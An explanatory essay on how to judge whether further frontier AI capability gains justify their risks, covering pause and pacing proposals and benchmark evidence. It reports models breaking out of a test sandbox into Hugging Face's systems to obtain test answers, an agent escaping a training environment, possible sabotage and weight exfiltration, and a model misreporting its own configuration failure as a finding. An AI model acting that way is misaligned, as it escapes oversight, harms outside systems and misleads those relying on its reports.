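# Criteria for deciding when further frontier AI capability gains are worth their risks

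## What is being decided, and by whom

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They write software, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each company repeatedly has to decide whether to make its best model more capable, and governments have to decide whether to leave that choice to the companies.

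The choice is hard because the same abilities are often both useful and dangerous. A system that writes good code can also help an attacker write malware. The question is whether the next capability gain would add enough benefit, beyond what full use of existing models would provide, to justify the added risk. A capability gain is any increase in what the best models can do, whatever method produces it.

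### How a model becomes more capable

A model is a very large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

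Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, such as a large set of medical scans. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those rewarded. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences, but in mathematics and programming it can come from automatically verifying a result or running the code.

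A finished model can perform better without any change to its weights if it gets more computing power when it is used. Reasoning systems use that power to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that responded immediately answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model worked through pencils, candles and coffee beans before correctly answering "coffee bean".

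Developers also write software that connects the model to a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and lets it plan and act in repeated steps. The result is an AI agent, which can pursue a goal with much less supervision than a chatbot needs.

Earlier capability gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used when models are run. A rule that limited only the size of pretraining runs would not restrict these other sources of gains.

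AI systems also now do part of the research that produces their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its next generation. If he is right, each decision to go further also affects how soon the next decision comes.

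### Training, internal use and release

A company first trains a model, then uses it inside the company, and only later, if at all, releases it to customers or the public. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the middle stage internal deployment, meaning that the system is available only to the organisation that developed it. The group expects that some highly advanced systems may never be released beyond that stage.

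Each stage carries its own dangers, described in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models. Once a model exists, thieves can steal its weights and use them without the developer's protections. Once staff can use it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. Release adds misuse by customers and the effects of mass adoption. Testing a model just before release, the usual practice in other industries, addresses only the dangers that release adds.

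The stages also differ in how easily a company can undo them. It can switch off internal use, or withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers, and the risk from that use ends. METR points out that training is much less reversible, because the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody trains or runs the model again. Publishing the weights is the least reversible step, since no one can recall the downloaded copies.

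When METR published this argument in January 2025, its examples were mostly hypothetical. A real one occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. Two of the company's models broke out of an isolated internal test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI, in a disclosure Nolan quotes, said it had never meant to release. A safety check required only before public release would never have applied to that prototype. Consistent with METR's point about weights, OpenAI not only deactivated the prototype but also encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

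### Five proposals that are easily confused

Critics of the race to build stronger models propose quite different restrictions, though newspapers tend to call all of them a "pause" or a "slowdown". The proposals differ in what they would do to the training of more capable models and in what would end the restriction.

| Proposal | Training of more capable models | What ends or loosens the restriction |
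|---|---|---|
| Stop | Banned, at least for a named kind of system | Nothing by default; those who want to resume must first win the argument |
| Pause | Halted | A date, or conditions that developers must meet |
| Pace | Continues, but more slowly | Safety work and society catching up |
| Cap capability | Continues up to a set level | A decision to raise the level |
| Restrict release only | Continues as before | A decision to allow wider access |

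The clearest example of "stop" is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Because this ban could also be lifted, the difference between stopping and pausing is partly a matter of degree. But the ban has no end date, and it applies to a kind of system that does not yet exist rather than to the next model.

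The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to halt training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not halt. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that the situation has since changed completely. Senator Bernie Sanders revived the demand in an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, calling for development to halt at once. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces the letter.

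Pacing is milder than its critics often assume. Amodei, who favours it, says it does not mean halting training. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". He and others expect automated research to speed progress up enormously, and they want to limit that acceleration. Someone who doesn't expect it will take "pacing" to mean slowing ordinary progress.

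A cap limits AI capability rather than the speed of development, so a company could in principle move as fast as it liked until it reached the cap. OpenAI proposed one in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, with limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

Restricting release is the only one of the five that governments have recently put into practice at the frontier. In the two months before late July 2026, Nolan reports, US export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and divide access to it into restricted tiers. Such measures can keep a dangerous ability away from the public, but they don't slow the laboratory, whose staff can keep using the model to build a stronger one. *Beware delaying public deployment*,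 an essay from the AI Futures Project's newsletter, warns that a long gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has may itself raise the risk of a takeover by an AI system or a small group of people who control one. It tentatively advises against delaying release unless development and internal use also slow down.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 when Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote about it soon afterwards. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

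The signatories say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

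The statement does not call for a slowdown now, or specify how much slowing would be enough or what evidence should trigger it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to back them. Sanders missed this distinction in his August letter, which described the statement as a call for "a pause button" and used it to support his demand that the companies pause immediately.

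The statement is a less certain guide to opinion inside the laboratories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough tally from launch day, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Senior researchers were heavily represented, but most staff did not sign, which is not clear evidence of their views either way.

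The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports several objections from people who distrust the request. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the signatories run these companies and "could just stop". Others suspected large firms of trying to shut out smaller rivals. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the wording was far too soft for a danger that large.

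### Who decides now

For now, the company that would train a more capable model decides whether to train it. Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as still "largely voluntary", with only a few jurisdictions turning parts of it into law.

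Existing legal duties are mostly to plan and disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call on frontier developers to plan for serious risks, including those from internal use, and to report on them. They do not require developers to get permission to train a model. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting a self-improvement loop run indefinitely and releasing whatever it produces.

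Companies say that competition limits their freedom more than the law does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary and that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that when the danger is great enough, stopping is rational even for a laboratory acting alone and makes it easier for the others to stop.

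There is a little evidence from OpenAI that a leading company can hold back alone, at least for a while. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says that it held back "at a real competitive cost", and it now argues for rules that would bind its rivals too.

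Many others want a say. Amodei has suggested a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with power to halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test models before broad release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). US Representative Ted Lieu has linked the employees' statement to a proposed "kill-switch" bill. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". However, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found in September that policymakers around the world remain divided on how to balance safety against innovation.

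Whoever decides will need a criterion, and the employees' statement doesn't specify one. One candidate is marginal usefulness, the benefit a further gain adds beyond what existing models could deliver if people used them fully. Another is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A regulator could instead limit the likelihood and severity of harm, or count only marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already create. Economists would weigh expected benefits against both the risk and what would be lost by delaying. Safety engineers are more likely to ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A cap on capability would need a way to measure it, such as a score for how well a model predicts text.

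## The argument that current systems are good enough

Some people think the question of marginal usefulness already has an answer. In their view, AI models now do most of what people need, so training stronger ones buys little and risks much. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Current models meet most practical needs.
2. Further capability gains would add little to those needs.
3. People can get the benefits they are still missing through diffusion (the spread of existing capabilities into actual use), better tools and smaller models.
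4. Further gains bring rising costs and dangers.
5. Developers should therefore pause scaling, the training of ever larger and more capable models.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* is based on a different argument. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, it rests on the danger of fully automated AI research. Someone could fear that and still think existing models are far from good enough. Mowshowitz says almost everyone who signed wants better chatbots, doctors and science.

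### Raffel's essay

*When will language models be good enough?*, by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), argues for the first three steps and part of the fourth. Raffel begins with a story from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and some people expected commercial space travel to come next. Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 was a secondary one. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Supersonic planes cost too much to build and fly, they made loud booms, and halving Atlantic crossing times wasn't worth it. Raffel wonders whether language models will develop the same way.

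He accepts that continued scaling could produce models with superhuman ability at most computer-based tasks, but he suggests that at some point the improvement will no longer justify the money or the externalities (burdens on other people), such as energy use. Citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he writes that training costs grow roughly fivefold a year. He also cites leaked financial documents that put OpenAI's training costs at about $10 billion.

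The fivefold figure is too high. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, but its cost grows 3.5-fold. Most of the difference comes from better chips, because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. Starting from $10 billion, three years of fivefold growth would bring the bill to $1.25 trillion. Growth of 3.5-fold would bring it to about $430 billion in that time, and to $1.25 trillion about ten months later. Raffel's problem would therefore still arise, but later.

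Raffel's main example of wasted capability comes from *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026). Willison noticed an unwanted scrollbar in a program he was writing, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 a screenshot and a one-line request, and left his desk. The model built test pages, tried several browsers, devised its own way to take screenshots and wrote a small web server to collect measurements. The fix was two lines of CSS, the code that controls a web page's appearance. At full price the session would have cost about $12. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and asks what the extra capability provided except "the ability to be lazy".

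Willison's account only partly supports Raffel. Partway through the job, Fable triggered a safety guardrail and the session switched to Opus, a weaker Anthropic model, which completed the fix using the techniques recorded in the transcript. So a weaker model was enough once the tools existed, as Raffel says. But Fable had invented those tools, and without it Willison would have had to build them himself.

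Raffel also points to small open-weight models, which anyone can download. These reportedly run on modest home computers and, with good supporting software, come close to the best closed models of late 2025 in usefulness as coding agents. He suggests that "perhaps the most prudent path" is to work harder at shrinking good-enough models instead of scaling. He is advising researchers on where to put their effort and does not ask governments to halt anything. The downsides he considers are expense and externalities such as energy use, not catastrophe, so reaching step five from his essay requires a claim about danger from another source.

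### Diffusion and smaller models as an alternative

The third step has the most evidence behind it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these figures in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a new AI method has little economic effect until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations change to take advantage of them. Each stage can only happen so fast. Their main precedent is electricity. Productivity gains remained hard to find for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around the production line, and more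 powerful generators would not have shortened that wait by much.

ChatGPT provides a smaller and more recent example. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. With GPT-5, OpenAI added software that chose the appropriate model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically, so a change in the product delivered a benefit that had been available for months.

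*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) suggests that current systems may have much unused ability. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months. A model that produced results faster would have been of little use to them, since they were already short of time to check the results they had.

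Smaller models could handle much of everyday use. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal device against frontier models, using a million real queries. The small models successfully answered 88.7% of them, although accuracy varied by subject. Training a model to a given level of performance is also getting cheaper. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. With improvements in chips included, the cost would fall about 4.2-fold a year. If both trends held, a level of ability that cost $10 billion to train today would cost about $560 million in two years.

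*A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), turns this preference into a procedure. It recommends that organisations define what a task requires, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement with a verified safety margin. The paper says buyers seldom take the first step, and cites a finding that 56% of organisations place large computing workloads without first assessing the total cost of ownership. It also recommends a cap on total resource use, because efficiency savings can disappear if people use more AI.

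A rule for choosing models is much weaker than a rule against training them, though. A hospital can use the smallest sufficient model for its records while a laboratory uses the largest one available for chemistry. The white paper concludes that scaling should be neither the automatic choice nor always discouraged. Small models also depend partly on large ones, because developers commonly make them by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. A halt at the frontier would therefore eventually limit the large models available to distill.

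Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fifth step. They hold that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of development matters less than either enthusiasts or critics suppose. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also object to what they call extraordinary government interventions, which restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of wrongdoers, and bypass the normal process of making law. A mandatory pause on scaling would do at least the first two. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

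But a model's dangers can spread faster than its benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm with a tool before organisations adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test, when one of the models involved was not yet available to customers. If a new model's dangers arrive within weeks and most of its benefits take years, slow diffusion becomes a reason for restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

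### Most needs and most value

The first two steps count needs, which can mislead because some needs matter more than others. In *Intelligence per Watt*, small models did not successfully answer 11.3% of queries. If each of those queries were worth about eight times as much as each of the others, they would hold half the total value. The study did not measure value, so it does not show the actual ratio. It also covered only single questions with single answers, which leaves out long tasks such as Willison's debugging session. Because it compared small models with the frontier of late 2025, it cannot show what a model beyond that frontier would add.

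Another weakness of query records is that people ask only for things they think a model can do. Few users in 2024 would have asked a chatbot to spend weeks developing a scientific field. Now that agents can do this, some researchers want it, along with better ways to check the results. Because people fit their requests to the tools they have, a survey of needs at any moment will tend to show that existing tools meet most of them.

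Raffel asks whether a model needs to settle Erdős conjectures, famous open problems in mathematics, when a user wants a taco recipe. It does not, but a discovery can benefit many people who never asked for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives them. A record of user requests might count that run as one query, even though many people could benefit from the result.

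Even this example does not clearly favour more capable models. OpenAI used an internal model, but the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same kind of problem for about a year with Claude and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. By mid-August they had proved similar breakdowns for two related systems of equations, without using ten thousand agents. A supporter of the good-enough argument could say that this is typical, and that a pause would delay many discoveries or make them more laborious, but not prevent them. This reply is weaker when the delayed discovery is a medical treatment, because people may die waiting for it.

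### Why supersonic airliners failed

Supersonic airliners failed because too few people would pay for them. AI has not reached that point. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, though growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Meta plans one more than twice as large by January 2028. This spending shows that companies expect stronger models to be profitable, but investors can be wrong, and profitable models won't necessarily benefit the public.

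The comparison has two other weaknesses. Supersonic flight stayed expensive, whereas the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance keeps falling. Also, a faster airliner didn't help engineers design the next one, but AI models increasingly do, so a stronger model can be worth more to its developer than customers would pay for its answers. That gives the developer a reason to continue even if most users have stopped noticing the improvements.

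Forecasts that scaling will soon stop producing large gains also have a poor record. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described projections of how often AI-written programs would pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. Spending $1 billion would apparently raise it only to 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. But record pass rates were already higher than those figures when CSET published them, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. This is good evidence for Raffel's view that ingenuity can replace scale, but it also shows that projections of diminishing returns can quickly go out of date.

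Even if stronger models are a bad bargain, that does not by itself justify a pause, because the people paying for them should eventually stop without being ordered to, as they did with supersonic airliners. A pause makes sense if some of the harm falls on people other than the decision-makers, or if the decision-makers cannot stop even when they want to. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who regretted missing the chance to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, argues that the leading companies face market competition and must justify their valuations, and that rapid change could strain social institutions that are already fragile. Supersonic airliners also affected people who had not bought tickets, since those beneath the flight path heard the boom. Similarly, the fourth step supports public intervention only when it includes harms to outsiders, and the harms that might justify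 stopping all frontier training are much larger than the cost of electricity.

### What would keep changing during a pause

Halting training would not stop AI capability from growing. Gusev and Bernal Neira built their research system from coding agents that anyone could buy, and Opus fixed Willison's bug with existing methods. Raffel argues that builders can do more with the models they have, and he cites a recently developed AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, which reportedly combines a middling local model with sophisticated software. Criminals can also use better software to get more out of existing models.

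This creates a problem for anyone who wants both the third step and the fifth. The third step relies on better tools to deliver the benefits that scaling would otherwise have brought. But if better tools let the best models do more, they also increase capabilities, with some of the same dangers. A pause that covered only large training runs would allow those gains to continue, while one strict enough to prevent them would also stop much of the work meant to make up for the benefits lost in the pause. The likely compromise is to stop training larger models but keep building tools, which would slow the growth of danger but still require developers to keep testing the systems built on old models.

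Stopping at today's capabilities might also hold back safety research. Some researchers hope to use stronger models to find flaws in AI systems and to check work that people can no longer follow. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments against slowing down, including the view that safety work is best done just before building the systems it is meant to make safe. If so, a long pause at today's level would give researchers more time, but the systems available to study would be less useful for their work.

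The best reply is that safeguards need time more than they need stronger models. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that institutions change over years while models improve over months, so a policy or safeguard designed for today's models takes effect only after newer ones have replaced them. They conclude that institutions should plan for rising capabilities, and they do not call for a pause. But their observation is a better argument for a pause than the claim that people have no use for better models. A temporary halt would give institutions time to finish safeguards while the models they were designed for are still in use. Its proponents would need to specify what must be finished before training resumes, and the argument that current systems are good enough does not do this.

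### Stopping now or at human level

People have called AI good enough before. A Taipei Times column from November 2024 described the models of the day as "already powerful" and welcomed a pause in which businesses could redesign their work and regulators could write better rules. If developers had stopped then, the open models that Raffel praised in 2026 would not exist. Supporters of stopping now can fairly answer that the dangers have grown since. But then the level of danger determines when to stop, and the usefulness of current systems only affects how much people would lose by stopping.

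Many people who take the danger seriously would still go further before pausing. Dickens (2026) describes their position in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* before arguing against it. By human level he means AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people or better. Those who want to wait until then argue that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before that point, and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Amodei's remark that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about later ones lends the second claim some support. Others would set the limit at superhuman ability. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in October 2026, said society may want to limit how intelligent systems can become. He notes that the means of enforcing such a limit do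 not yet exist, and that no single laboratory or country could impose it.

Dickens thinks waiting would make the stop harder, mainly because human-level AI would be so valuable that industry would lobby hard against a halt. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, even a human-level system would take years to earn its full return. But the pressure to continue can build well before the benefits arrive, because investors pay for profits they expect and are already financing data centres that will open in 2028.

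His second argument is that a later pause would be harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and will probably be better at the latter because progress there is easier to measure. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do work that once needed a team of PhDs, an inspector will struggle to find it. Falling training costs would also make a later pause harder to enforce. They would weaken a pause that began today too, because each year more people could afford to reach the forbidden level. But an early pause would at least start while frontier research still needs large, visible organisations.

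Dickens also doubts that a company would judge the risk fairly, because stopping would mean a certain loss of profit to avoid an uncertain chance of disaster, and a competitor might cause the disaster anyway. OpenAI's interruptions to its frontier work in 2026 show that a leading company can stop for a while, but they are weak evidence of whether it would stay stopped once it had a system able to do most jobs. Dickens thinks it unwise to rely on governments and companies still being able to carry out a plan that begins after such a system has transformed the economy.

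Dickens offers one important argument on the other side. The public already dislikes AI, and if it starts to take people's jobs, anger may create more political will for a pause than profits create against it. He hopes this will happen soon, but does not think campaigners should wait for it. He also admits that campaigners may not fully control the date, because AI may already have reached human level by the time governments have agreed on a pause and worked out how to run one.

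## Marginal usefulness: what the next capability gain adds

A stronger model might be worth having even if current models were good enough for most people. To judge whether it is, a decision-maker needs to estimate the marginal usefulness of the capability gain, which is the benefit people would get with the gain minus the benefit they would get from existing models if they used them fully.

Suppose existing models could do 30 of an office's 100 regular tasks, but the staff use them for only 10. If a new model could do 36, its marginal usefulness is 6 tasks. Comparing it with the office's current use would give a gain of 26, but that figure includes 20 tasks that existing models could already do.

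"Fully used" needs a limit, since people can get a lot out of an old model if they build enough tools around it. That labour costs money, which should be subtracted from the existing model's benefit. In Willison's debugging session, Fable 5 added the work of building the tools. Raffel treats this as a licence for laziness, but it would save an employer wages.

The benefit of a capability gain also depends on who is assessing it. A developer looks mainly at private value, meaning what buyers will pay, but a government should look at social value, which includes benefits and harms to people who never buy the model. For example, a drug discovery may be worth far more to patients than the laboratory paid for the computing. A model that takes customers from a nearly identical rival earns its developer a lot but gives the public little.

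Typical users and users with very hard problems will also disagree about how much a capability gain adds, and the companies price their models accordingly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, saying that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their test around fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. An average over all users would miss most of the value in those fields.

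### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring usefulness directly. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly through freelance platforms, ranging from architecture and animation to data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the professional, and three human evaluators compared the results. A project counted as automated if at least two of them thought a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

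In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects. By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

That is very fast progress, but the marginal usefulness of Fable 5.2 is the difference between its 41.3% and the scores of models people could already use, not the full rise from 2.5%. Anthropic lists 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 added about 20 points, or 48 projects in a set of 240.

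Better use of the older models might have closed part of that gap. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two software setups, it automated 0.8% of projects in one and 1.7% in the other. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. Some of the rise since October 2025 therefore came from better tools, which people could have built during a pause in training.

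The 2.5% of projects that Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because they were mostly cheap ones. Mazeika and colleagues also define autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of completing the whole set of projects falls when each goes to the cheapest human or AI that can do it acceptably. Comparing autoflation with and without a new model gives a good approximation of the model's marginal usefulness to clients. If an agent that costs $50 can already complete a $200 project, a new agent that completes it for $150 adds no savings.

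The index leaves out tutoring, team projects and other work that involves talking with the client, so it can't represent remote work as a whole. But its pass mark is realistic, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) show why that matters in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

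A model that improves from 50% to 65% on a task saves its supervisor some effort. A model that meets the standard expected of an employee is much more useful, because the supervisor can hand the task over. Fable 5.1 met that standard on one basic chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates. But Hong (2026) tested the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. A capability gain can nearly double the number of freelance projects AI can do and still leave a particular employer unable to hand over its work.

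### Why a small gain in reliability can matter so much

Long tasks require high reliability at each step, because one bad step can ruin all the others. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it completes the whole task 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 20-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
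| 90% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

If each step of a task must succeed and steps fail independently, raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on a 20-step task from about 12% to 82%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds another 16 points, and after that there is almost nothing left to gain. On a 200-step task, a system with 99% per-step reliability is still nearly useless because it succeeds only about 13% of the time. The improvement to 99.9% is the valuable one there, since it raises the success rate to about 82%.

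Checking an older model's work can sometimes improve results as much as using a stronger model. If a test catches every wrong step and the model gets a second, independent try, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, because both tries fail only 1% of the time. A stronger model therefore adds less where checking is easy, as it often is in programming, and more where only an expert could spot the mistake.

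*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The best five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

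GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered about 70% correctly on all sixteen tries, but it scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. The 20-step calculation can therefore exaggerate both how quickly errors build up and how much trying again helps. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its tries, where another attempt would probably fail too.

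Using a model differently can matter as much as replacing it. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% of families with low reasoning effort to 67.6% with high effort. That 32-point gain is larger than the 24-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the same measure. But extra reasoning helped much less with pictures, and mistakes in seeing made up 73% of the wrong answers, so better vision may require better models.

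Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual human testers also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions (one per family). A longer job does not always give a model more chances to make a mistake. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time a professional needed increased. Some jobs that take a person hours, such as digital art, take a model minutes, while playtesting a game in real time remains difficult for models.

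### The physicist's problem

The case for stronger models should be clearest for people with the hardest problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. To solve one of the problems, a person would normally find a paper about a five-dimensional black hole, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically.

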